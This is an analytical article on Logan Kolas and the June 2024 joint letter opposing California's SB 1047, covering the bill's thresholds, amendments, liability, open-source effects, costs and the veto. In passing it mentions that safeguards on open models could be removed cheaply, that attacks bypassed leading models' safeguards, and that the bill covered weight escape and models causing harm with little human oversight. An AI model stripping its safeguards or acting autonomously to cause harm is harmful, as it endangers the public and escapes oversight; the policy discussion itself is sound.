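# Logan Kolas's Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill SB 1047

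## Kolas, the bill and the letter against it

Logan Kolas is an American technology policy analyst who opposed Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The main record of Kolas's position is a joint letter to Wiener and the legislature, which Kolas and nine others signed in June 2024.

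Kolas had worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and then as an economic policy analyst at the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio. The Buckeye Institute's page *Logan Kolas* collects work from July 2023 to April 2024 on visas for skilled workers, data privacy, AI in healthcare and "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies test new products under relaxed rules. The privacy work contains no objection to state legislation as such. An August 2023 brief urged states to act because Congress had not, but also to harmonize their rules, and warned that a patchwork could cost businesses and consumers $98 billion to $112 billion a year. By June 2024 Kolas was director of technology policy at the American Consumer Institute, whose stated aim is consumer welfare in a free market.

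### How SB 1047 worked

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, as a set of basic precautions for the few companies building extremely powerful models, with no new obligations for startups. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California.

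The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), concerned catastrophes, which it called "critical harms". These included the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causing mass casualties, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, and other similarly serious harms. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

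A model was a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps counted to measure computation) and that computation cost more than $100 million. The developer was to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, using average cloud prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer. From 2027, a state agency was to update the computing thresholds every year. In June 2024, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computation needed to qualify, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the committee's hearing on the bill.

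The developer's duties began before training. The company had to protect the model against theft and tampering. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and all derivative models (copies and modified versions) under its control. And it had to write a safety and security protocol, the document on which most of the other duties rested. The protocol had to set out:

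- protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard of what a sensible person would do in the circumstances;
- a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including after someone had modified them;
- the conditions under which the developer would order a shutdown.

Senior staff had to take responsibility for compliance. The developer also had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect things such as trade secrets and public safety, and give the state Attorney General the unredacted version on request.

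Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could reasonably cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer made this judgment without needing the state's approval in advance, but the state could challenge it afterwards.

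Other duties lasted as long as the model was in use. From 1 January 2026, the bill required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves). The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and planned a public cluster called CalCompute.

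The bill left enforcement to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages, an injunction and civil penalties. The main penalty applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, it could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one, 30 percent. For a model just over the cost threshold, those maximums come to about $10 million and $30 million. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models.

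### How the text changed

The legislature rewrote the bill several times and, by the final vote, had removed some of the provisions that critics attacked in the spring. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the dates of the printed versions, and LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) gives the committee votes. The table takes the last floor votes from the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

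| Date (2024) | Stage | What the text contained or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced in the Senate | Duties for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 | Bill moves to the Assembly |
| 5 June | Amended | Limited duty exemption; thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million; Frontier Model Division funded by fees; certifications under penalty of perjury. The joint letter addresses this text |
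| 20 June | Amended after the Assembly privacy committee's 8–0 vote on 18 June | Limited duty exemption removed; outside audits mandatory from 2028; Frontier Model Division placed under a five-member board |
| 3 July | Amended after an Assembly committee's 9–1 vote on 2 July | Enforcement provisions rewritten |
| 19 and 22 August | Amended | Frontier Model Division, its fees and the perjury penalty removed; reports go to the Attorney General; audits start in 2026 |
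| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 | Final text |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 30–9 | Final text |
| 29 September | Governor vetoes the bill | |

Sources differ slightly on the Assembly vote. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced it that day as 49–15, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The bill history and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), which tracks media law, list it as 48–16.

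The letter's first objection rests on the limited duty exemption, which freed developers from most of the bill's requirements for a qualifying model. Under the 5 June text, a developer could decide before training began that a planned model qualified. The developer had to be able to give "reasonable assurance", defined as less than full or practical certainty, that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. One way to do this was to show that the model would be no more capable than an existing model that plainly lacked such capabilities. The developer then certified the decision, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. A developer who made an honest mistake faced no penalty if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until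 they complied with the full set of duties. A developer who claimed no exemption could still train the model, but had to meet those duties from the start.

An earlier draft called the same kind of decision a "positive safety determination". SIIA (2024), a software industry association that opposed the bill, dismissed the new wording as mostly a change in terminology.

In June the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption that critics had singled out. In its analysis, the committee found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the arrangement a "perpetual catch-22". That was close to the letter's complaint. But the committee also thought it made little sense to excuse some very large models from a bill that treated very large models as inherently risky. After the amendment every developer of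 a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks, which made the bill stricter for anyone who might have used the exemption.

The August changes moved the bill further toward the critics' position. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, credited them to talks with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders. According to the official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the changes removed the Frontier Model Division and its power to charge fees, and replaced the certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement to the Attorney General. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that a nine-member board replaced the planned sub-agency and that the existing Government Operations Agency became responsible for updating the thresholds.

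### The joint letter

The copy of the letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics carries no date. ALEC Action (2024), one of the signing groups, records that the signers submitted it on 14 June 2024, four days before the privacy committee's hearing. Besides Kolas, they were:

- Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute
- Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics
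- Lisa B. Nelson of ALEC Action
- Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation
- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute
- Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute
- Nathan Leamer of the Digital First Project
- Vance Ginn, formerly chief economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget

Most of these are free-market or technology policy groups, and none was a company that the bill would have regulated. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it would have regulated, opposed it separately, as did various technology trade associations, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A campaign page from one of those associations, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, quotes the letter's warning of a "chilling effect" on research and names the American Consumer Institute first among the signers.

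The letter makes four numbered objections:

1. The limited duty exemption writes the "precautionary principle" into law (the idea that one must show something to be safe before going ahead), and would make developers guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models, on pain of civil and criminal liability for acts beyond their control.
2. Following safety guidance from several sources and paying fees for the Frontier Model Division would be slow and expensive for many AI companies, and could drive businesses and startups out of a state that already had a budget deficit and relied on capital gains taxes.
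3. The definition of a covered model would cause confusion, give the Division a motive to investigate companies' finances, and regulate one developer "in perpetuity" while a competitor who trained a model six months later, when computing was cheaper, might escape altogether.
4. The precautionary principle and liability together are incompatible with the way people have long developed and shared open-source software, and would gradually phase out open-source models near the frontier, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

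The signers also wrote that open-source AI had been essential to safety research, that the bill could slow progress in science and medicine, and that it would make California "an unfortunate outlier" by departing from the direction suggested by the US Senate's bipartisan working group on AI. They said they shared the goal of responsible development. Their objections are all to the method of regulation and its side effects. The letter does not discuss the dangers the bill was meant to address, including biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, or how likely an advanced model was to help with either.

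The letter ends with a request that the legislature make "substantial changes" to address these concerns or withdraw the bill, and an offer to help find another approach.

The signers must have had the 5 June version of the bill, which was still current on 14 June and was not replaced until 20 June. That version also contains the exemption, the fees and the two-part threshold that the letter discusses. However, the letter calls the bill the "Systems Act". The bill still had that title when the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analyzed the March version, but it had become the "Models Act" by the 16 April text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The old title is most likely left over from earlier drafting, since the term "limited duty exemption" was a recent amendment when SIIA wrote in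 May.

Parts of the letter soon went out of date as the bill changed. The exemption was gone within a week, and the Division, its fees and the perjury penalty were gone within about two months. The duty to "implement" all the safety guidance had softened to a duty to "consider" it. The $100 million threshold stayed, and so did civil liability and the developer's responsibility for derivative models, the parts of the bill that bear most directly on the third and fourth objections.

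## Liability for misuse and the effect on open-source models

The letter's first and fourth objections are strongest when read as one argument. A general-purpose AI model has so many uses that nobody can list every possible misuse in advance. SB 1047 would have held the developer responsible for the worst of that misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over who uses them and how, so a careful developer near the frontier would stop publishing them. The letter, which the International Center for Law & Economics hosts, does not state all of these steps, but its prediction of "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI" depends on every one.

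The loss of control is the easiest step of the argument to accept. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, also argued a year after the veto that developers have little control over how others modify or use a model once it is in circulation, especially if its weights are public. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly defends the bill, reports that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

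In *A Healthcare World Reimagined*, Hederman and Kolas (2024) had already warned that state AI laws would make bringing products to market "more expensive, confusing, and legally treacherous for smaller, newer developers". One of their recommendations is headed "Presume Innovation Innocent", which is close to the opposite of the precautionary principle that the letter attacks. Their warning is about small firms and inconsistent state rules, though, and the argument about published weights comes from the joint letter.

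### Did the bill demand a guarantee?

The letter claims that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused for various harmful purposes". The 5 June text required only "reasonable assurance", which the California Legislature expressly distinguished from certainty. Earlier drafts had required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The June requirement also applied only to the catastrophes specified in the bill, and only where the model made them significantly easier to cause.

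Still, the assurance had to cover even hazardous capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring them out. The letter's complaint about judging a model "even before training begins" also had some basis beyond the exemption. A developer without an exemption could not start training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. The developer therefore had to assess a model that didn't exist yet, although it only had to rule out unreasonable risk, not guarantee that no such harm would occur.

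The letter's best support on this point comes from the Assembly privacy committee, which backed the bill. Its analysis said the original developer would be responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model even after someone else had retrained it with nearly a third of the original computation, and added that "it is not clear that this is possible." The committee compared the 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model learns from) used to train GPT-4, according to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, with the 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, after which OpenAI reported that a retrained model's behavior began to change. The first number is 65 million times the second. A developer would have to anticipate a huge range of changes, any of which might make a safe model unsafe.

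In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", having already dropped the ban on starting to train. Brookings judged that the new standard was probably less rigorous but gave developers more legal certainty, because courts had centuries of precedent for it. It also suspected that opponents' talk of proofs and guarantees had helped cause the change. Those criticisms were of other opponents, including a group of Caltech researchers, but they also apply to the joint letter's wording.

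### The exemption was optional

According to the letter, the supposed guarantee comes from the limited duty exemption. In the 5 June text, the exemption was an optional way to avoid the duties. A developer without an exemption had to test the model after training to see whether it qualified, which gave the developer a second chance to claim one.

That second route weakens the "catch-22" that the California Chamber of Commerce described, in which a developer needed an exemption to train a model but had to train it to get the exemption. The text allowed training without an exemption. A fair objection for the Chamber and the letter would be that the early exemption was hard to use for a model unlike earlier ones, since a developer would have had little to base the assurance on.

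Some supporters of regulation regretted the exemption's removal. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the removal sad because it made the bill more costly without improving safety. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi had expected any company training a model with no more than $100 million of computing to qualify for an exemption in 2026, because somebody else would already have trained a bigger model.

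The exemption was particularly useful to open-source developers. A company that could show its model lacked dangerous capabilities, even after retraining, could have published the weights and avoided most of the bill's requirements. The committee addressed the letter's first objection by removing the exemption, but this made the fourth objection somewhat stronger.

### Criminal and civil liability

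The letter warns of "criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control". The criminal liability came from the perjury penalty on developers' certifications. The 5 June text did not make it a crime to build a model that someone else misused.

Brookings notes that perjury under California law requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false. Wiener likewise told other critics that "good faith mistakes are not perjury." Prosecutors seldom charge perjury and win convictions even less often. Some people worried that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision aggressively, which is a more defensible concern than the one in the letter. The provision was removed in August, and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that only civil penalties for false statements remained.

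Civil liability survived in a narrower form. Under the 5 June text, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction or for deletion of a model only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat. The text set no such condition for civil penalties, though these could not apply to violations before 2026. The final text instead required harm or an imminent threat for penalties, and only a violation for an injunction.

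Brookings wrote that under the final rule, the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that injunctions remained available even without actual or imminent critical harm, and the California Legislature's final text supports that reading. Both accounts overstate the harm required for penalties, which did not have to reach the scale of a critical harm. The underlying violation still had to be the developer's own, such as a failure to take reasonable care, so a third party's crime was not enough.

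### A release, a retraining and an attack

Suppose a company called Alder spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. A second company, Birch, retrains the model on new data and publishes its own version. Someone then uses Birch's version in a cyberattack that causes $600 million of damage to a power grid.

Under both texts, Alder's main duties came before publication. It had to test the model, put safeguards in place and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The 5 June text also required Alder to set "reasonable requirements" for companies like Birch and give them enough information to work out whether they had crossed the retraining threshold. That threshold determined who was responsible for Birch's version. In June it was 25 percent of the original computation, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP in this example. In the final text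 it was 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost above $10 million.

| Birch's retraining | 5 June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, $1 million | Alder answers for Birch's version | Birch has no developer duties; Alder probably still answers |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $40 million | Alder answers for Birch's version | Birch is the developer of a new covered model |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $60 million | Birch's version no longer counts as a derivative of Alder's | Birch is the developer of a new covered model |

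The $10 million figure doesn't affect this example, because 3 × 10^25 FLOP already costs $30 million at Alder's prices. It would start to matter once computing became about three times cheaper. Its purpose was to protect smaller companies. Calvin adds that retraining by earlier users didn't count toward the total, so Birch would have duties only if it crossed the whole threshold by itself.

The "probably" in the first row reflects an oddity in the bill's drafting. Thezvi wrote that the original developer stayed responsible for any version retrained for less than $10 million, and this seems to have been the intention. But the final text defines a retrained copy as a derivative only if the retraining cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, Birch's $1 million version is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. Alder might still have been liable, since the Attorney General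 could argue that publishing the original weights had itself "materially enabled" the attack, and Alder had to consider modifications in its testing anyway. A court would have had to decide whether Alder was liable.

If Alder had tested carefully and had good reason to believe the release was safe, the attack alone would not make it liable. If it had published with little testing, and the Attorney General could link that failure to the damage, Alder could face a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation, plus damages. The attacker had no duties under SB 1047 but would be subject to ordinary criminal law.

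Alder also would not have needed a way to switch off Birch's copy. The 5 June text limited a "full shutdown" to machines in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or a computing cluster operator, and it excluded models that the owner licensed to everyone without negotiation. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was hard to interpret. The June rewrite dropped it. The new text covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but it put no such limit on "a covered model". Brookings accepts that this could have caused confusion when the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. The August text limited the duty to models "controlled by a developer". The joint letter never mentions the shutdown rule, so its fourth objection has to rest on liability.

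### Would developers have stopped publishing?

*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on a website supporting the bill, states that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it for safety and making a reasonable determination about the result. Brookings says the bill would make open release harder if a jury found that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions fell short of reasonable care. It considers such a finding possible because people can remove safeguards cheaply. But it adds that ordinary negligence law may already impose a similar standard, in which case the bill would change little.

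That second reply only partly answers the objection. Negligence suits mostly follow an injury, whereas SB 1047 prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk and let the Attorney General go to court before anyone was hurt. The final text also voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill onto users in exchange for access. Open-source licenses have traditionally offered software "as is" and disclaimed the author's responsibility for the consequences. Such a disclaimer would not have protected Alder, which gives some support to the letter's claim that the bill was incompatible with how people have shared software for decades.

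Open and closed developers also differ in how they can limit misuse. A company that keeps its weights private can build a model with dangerous capabilities and still argue that its filters, monitoring and account bans make the risk acceptable. Releasing the weights removes most of those protections, so the developer has to rely much more on the model lacking those capabilities. Because courts could compare a developer's safety protocol with its rivals', an open release might look careless if most of those rivals were closed.

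Critics could therefore accept the reasonable care standard and still expect it to discourage developers from publishing model weights. A jury would decide what was reasonable after a disaster, with no earlier cases about published weights to guide it. To avoid that trial, a company might withhold a model it thought was safe. Adam Thierer, who signed the letter with Kolas, made a similar argument about Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In R Street's *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*, he predicted that "ambiguity about liability will haunt developers and investors" and that small firms and open-source developers would suffer most.

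This is a plausible account of how companies behave, but the letter offers no evidence for the size of the effect. It also overstates the bill's reach. It predicts a phasing out near "today's frontier", yet the models then at the frontier were well below the bill's size threshold. The letter acknowledges that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model". The pressure would have fallen on later, larger models, mainly those whose developers could not make a good case that publication was safe. Whether that is a drawback depends on how dangerous those models would be, which the letter does not discuss.

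The same limit applies to the letter's point about research. The letter calls open-source AI essential to safety work and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which generally requires access to the weights. NTIA (2024), the federal agency then reviewing open models, agreed that they might speed up safety research but warned that they might also increase "the scale and likelihood of harms". Researchers would have kept access to every model already published but could have lost open access to some of the largest future ones, which could matter a good deal if dangerous behavior appears only at that size. The final text allowed "reasonable evaluation" before release, so a developer could perhaps have let selected outsiders study a model it was unwilling to publish. This would be worse for researchers than open access because they would need the company's permission.

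In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that open tools would likely become the "cornerstone" of AI development by startups and researchers worldwide, because they are cheap and easy to modify. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047. Neither their optimism nor the later success or decline of open models can settle whether the letter's forecast was right, because Newsom vetoed the bill and no company ever had to decide whether to publish a covered model under it.

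## Compliance costs, the size threshold and California's economy

The letter's second, economic objection is that safety guidance and fees would burden "many AI companies", and that "even a marginal shift" of startups to other states could hurt California's budget. The copy hosted by the International Center for Law & Economics doesn't quantify any of these effects. Kolas's earlier privacy brief, from the Buckeye Institute in 2023, did estimate what a patchwork of state laws would cost.

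### Who would have paid

Had the bill applied in June 2024, it would have cost developers almost nothing, because no known model was large enough to be covered. Wiener expected the duties to fall on "a very small handful" of developers, according to the committee analyses that CalMatters reproduces. For comparison, Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce published, counted 5,605 California companies in AI, data, science and engineering, and software.

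The number of companies covered by the bill would probably have grown from a handful. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the bill's computing threshold. Even so, "many AI companies" is a poor description of the firms that would have had to comply.

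The fees look modest beside what those firms spend. They had to cover the Division's reasonable costs, and in August 2024 the state's Government Operations Agency estimated that the Division and its board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Five developers splitting that cost equally would each have paid $1 million to $2 million a year, or 1 to 2 percent of the computing cost of the cheapest model covered. The estimate is for the July version of the bill, which gave the Division extra work such as accrediting auditors, so the fees might have been lower under the version the letter addresses.

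The fees disappeared in August along with the Division. Much of the remaining work passed to the Government Operations Agency, at a cost to the state's General Fund that the later analyses describe as "unknown but potentially significant". The change left developers better off but moved the expense to the state budget, about which the letter had expressed concern.

Other costs to developers rose because outside audits, which were optional in the version the letter addresses, later became compulsory. The official fiscal estimates cover only costs to government, so they include no figure for audits, testing or writing a safety protocol. The privacy committee called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. That is fair for companies that were doing so, but documenting a procedure for an auditor and the Attorney General costs more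 than following it informally.

### Startups that build on other companies' models

Wiener argued that most AI startups, and everyone who builds applications, would have "zero new duties". Dozens of startups and the startup investor Y Combinator opposed the bill anyway. The bill could still hurt a startup with no new duties, because the company whose model it uses might raise prices, delay a release or decide not to publish the weights.

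Higher prices would probably have been a minor problem. A $2 million fee, spread across all the customers of a company that spends over $100 million on one training run, would add little to what each customer pays. Losing access to a model would matter much more, and that risk comes from the bill's liability rules. This risk is also the part of the economic case closest to Kolas's own writing, since his healthcare paper with Hederman focused mainly on small developers.

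The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would favor the largest companies because it held new "frontier models" to stricter standards than models derived from existing ones. But a startup's new model would have been subject to those standards only if the startup spent more than $100 million on computing.

The bill also contained help for startups, which the letter does not mention. CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, was partly intended for them, and the Chamber of Progress praised it despite opposing the rest of the bill. The July version required large developers and cluster operators to publish uniform prices. Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, wanted this rule because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled much of the cloud computing and many of the large models that smaller firms needed, and could offer favored partners better deals.

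### Would companies have left?

A developer could not easily have avoided the bill by moving to another state. The bill defined a developer by what it did, such as training a large enough model, regardless of where it was based. A developer that moved to Texas and kept offering its model to Californians would probably have had the same duties, although a court might have limited California's power over training done elsewhere. To be confident of avoiding those duties, the company would have had to give up the California market.

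This leaves a gap in the letter's argument. The companies the bill regulated had little to gain by moving, and most startups had no duties under it. Founders and investors might still have gone elsewhere because they expected the rules to tighten or thought the state had become hostile to AI, but that is a claim about business sentiment and needs evidence.

Encina Advisors made the boldest prediction. It concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave, though it said the loss was difficult to quantify. Its two main reasons were that startups could not be sure the $100 million threshold excluded them, and that established companies might be unable to rule out unreasonable risk, since researchers had found attacks that bypassed the safeguards on several leading models. Its study appeared on 12 August, a week before the legislature replaced "reasonable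 assurance" with "reasonable care".

Most of the study's figures show how much California had to lose. The state was home to 32 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes considered most promising, and Bay Area AI startups received $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world total. These figures don't show how many companies would leave because of SB 1047. They may even be a reason to expect companies to stay, since a founder who leaves the Bay Area also leaves its investors and engineers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another of the bill's sponsors, made this argument in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, writing that startups had a better chance of "massive success" in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country. Gandhi called the threats to leave exaggerated, but offered no figures on relocation either.

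California's experience under SB 53, the lighter law that followed, can't show whether SB 1047 would have hurt the state's AI industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill required developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but did "not prescribe any particular standards". AI companies that stay and grow under SB 53 might still have objected to SB 1047's audits, its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its penalties. If some companies leave, the reason could be taxes, housing costs or electricity prices. A useful test would compare companies near the threshold with similar companies well below it, but there would be very few to compare.

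### The state budget

The letter is right that California depends on capital gains taxes. Encina Advisors cites a state estimate that they raised $17.6 billion in 2023, up from $7.6 billion ten years earlier. (That is an increase of about 132 percent, not 32 percent as the study states.) AI companies accounted for only part of that money. California also taxes these gains mainly according to where the investor lives, so a company could move its headquarters without much effect on state revenue from them if its founders and shareholders stayed.

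The study's income tax figure is even harder to connect to the bill. The study estimates that 111,259 workers in one research industry paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023. That industry includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also most other research in engineering and the physical and life sciences. If 1 percent of all those workers had left, the state would have lost roughly $19 million a year.

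A 1 percent fall in capital gains tax revenue would have cost the state more, about $176 million. That is small beside a structural deficit that the state's Legislative Analyst put in the tens of billions of dollars over several years, but it is around ten times what the bill would have cost to run. The August estimates that CalMatters reproduces include the $5 million to $10 million for the Division and its board, about $7.4 million a year for CalCompute, and between the high hundreds of thousands and low millions for enforcement. The letter's claim that a "marginal shift" could hurt is therefore reasonable as arithmetic, but the letter gives no reason to think that SB 1047 would have caused a shift of that size.

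Like SB 1047, SB 53 has an enforcement cost, "likely in the low millions" each year for the Department of Justice, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

### What counts toward $100 million

The letter's third objection concerns the definition of a covered model, starting with the difficulty of determining what a training run costs. Encina Advisors quotes Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, who asks whether the total includes buying data, paying researchers, earlier training runs, or the people who rate a model's answers.

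These are real problems for anyone estimating a model's total cost. Fattorini and colleagues used three methods to estimate training costs, and found that chips and staff each accounted for tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. But the bill's $100 million threshold covered only computing power, even in the version the letter addresses, so salaries and data did not count. It was less clear whether failed or experimental runs did.

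The average cloud price that developers had to use was also imprecise. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that, in the same week of October 2026, the hourly price of the same Nvidia chip was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in a sample of advertised rates. A training run that cost $80 million at the lower price would cost $103 million at the higher one. A developer could defend either figure as reasonable, and a regulator might disagree.

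The concern in the letter that the Division would want to look into companies' finances has some basis, at least for training runs near the size threshold. For most of these runs, records of computing use would have mattered more than company accounts. The state could also have checked the customer records that the bill would have required operators of computing clusters to keep.

### Falling prices and unequal treatment

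The letter's sharpest criticism of the threshold is that a competitor six months behind a regulated company might escape regulation because computing had become cheaper. Whether this could happen depends on how fast computing prices fall and how far above the threshold the first company was.

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. These two thresholds coincide when computing costs $1 per 10^18 FLOP. Above that price, every training run over 10^26 FLOP also costs more than $100 million, so the dollar threshold makes no difference. If the price falls below that, a company can exceed 10^26 FLOP for less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover its model.

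Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar grew about 45 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, or 49 percent after adjusting for inflation. At 45 percent, the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by about 31 percent a year. Suppose a dollar buys exactly 10^18 FLOP when the first company trains its model, and a competitor later repeats the run.

| First company's cost | Competitor's cost six months later | Time until the same run costs $100 million |
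|---|---|---|
| $115 million | $95 million | 4 to 5 months |
| $150 million | $125 million | 13 months |
| $300 million | $249 million | 3 years |
| $1 billion | $830 million | 6 years |

The letter's example therefore works for a training run that costs up to about $120 million. Above that, a competitor six months behind would still have to comply. The problem affects models close to the threshold, and the largest developers were moving further above it as their spending grew.

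Prices don't fall this smoothly, either. Epoch AI's figures for buying chips show performance per dollar growing only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year. At 6 percent, the $115 million run would still cost about $112 million six months later. The bill instead used cloud rental prices, which were falling when the signers wrote. The lowest range of rates listed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, apparently for the H100, fell from $2.65–3.30 an hour in late 2023 to $2.15–2.45 in the third quarter of 2024.

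Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 later rose, from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The mix of listings changes from month to month, and newer chips do more work per hour, so the price of a FLOP may still have fallen. But for a company using the older chips, a training run that cost $90 million in October 2024 would have cost about $107 million in November 2026. That would have put the later competitor above the bill's $100 million threshold and made it subject to duties that the earlier company avoided.

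The letter's claim that the first company would be regulated "in perpetuity" is also too strong. The duties applied to a particular model for as long as it was available and did not cover the company's smaller models. The company could have ended most of these duties by withdrawing the model.

According to Brookings, the bill originally had only a computing-power threshold, and its drafters added the dollar test so that smaller companies could train large models as computing became cheaper. The competitor who escapes in the letter's example is therefore the sort of company the test was supposed to spare. The letter's complaint is also incompatible with that of Encina Advisors, which warned that growth in computing power would bring many more models under the bill, including those of startups. The dollar test prevented this unless a startup spent more than $100 million, and the letter objects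 to the test because it exempts competitors that spend less.

SB 1047's cost threshold was a crude way to protect small companies, because it measured a model's cost rather than its developer's size. A company as rich as Google could have trained a $95 million model and had no duties for it. SB 53 instead reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The dollar test also posed a safety problem, because two models trained with the same computation may be equally dangerous, whatever their developers paid. The privacy committee recognized that models above 10^26 FLOP might one day cost less than $100 million and still be capable of causing critical harm. The state agency could not have changed the dollar figure, so the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover those models. Removing the dollar test would have ended the unequal treatment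 criticized in the letter, but by regulating more companies.

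## The veto and Kolas's position since

Governor Newsom also objected to the size threshold, but not for the letter's reasons. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

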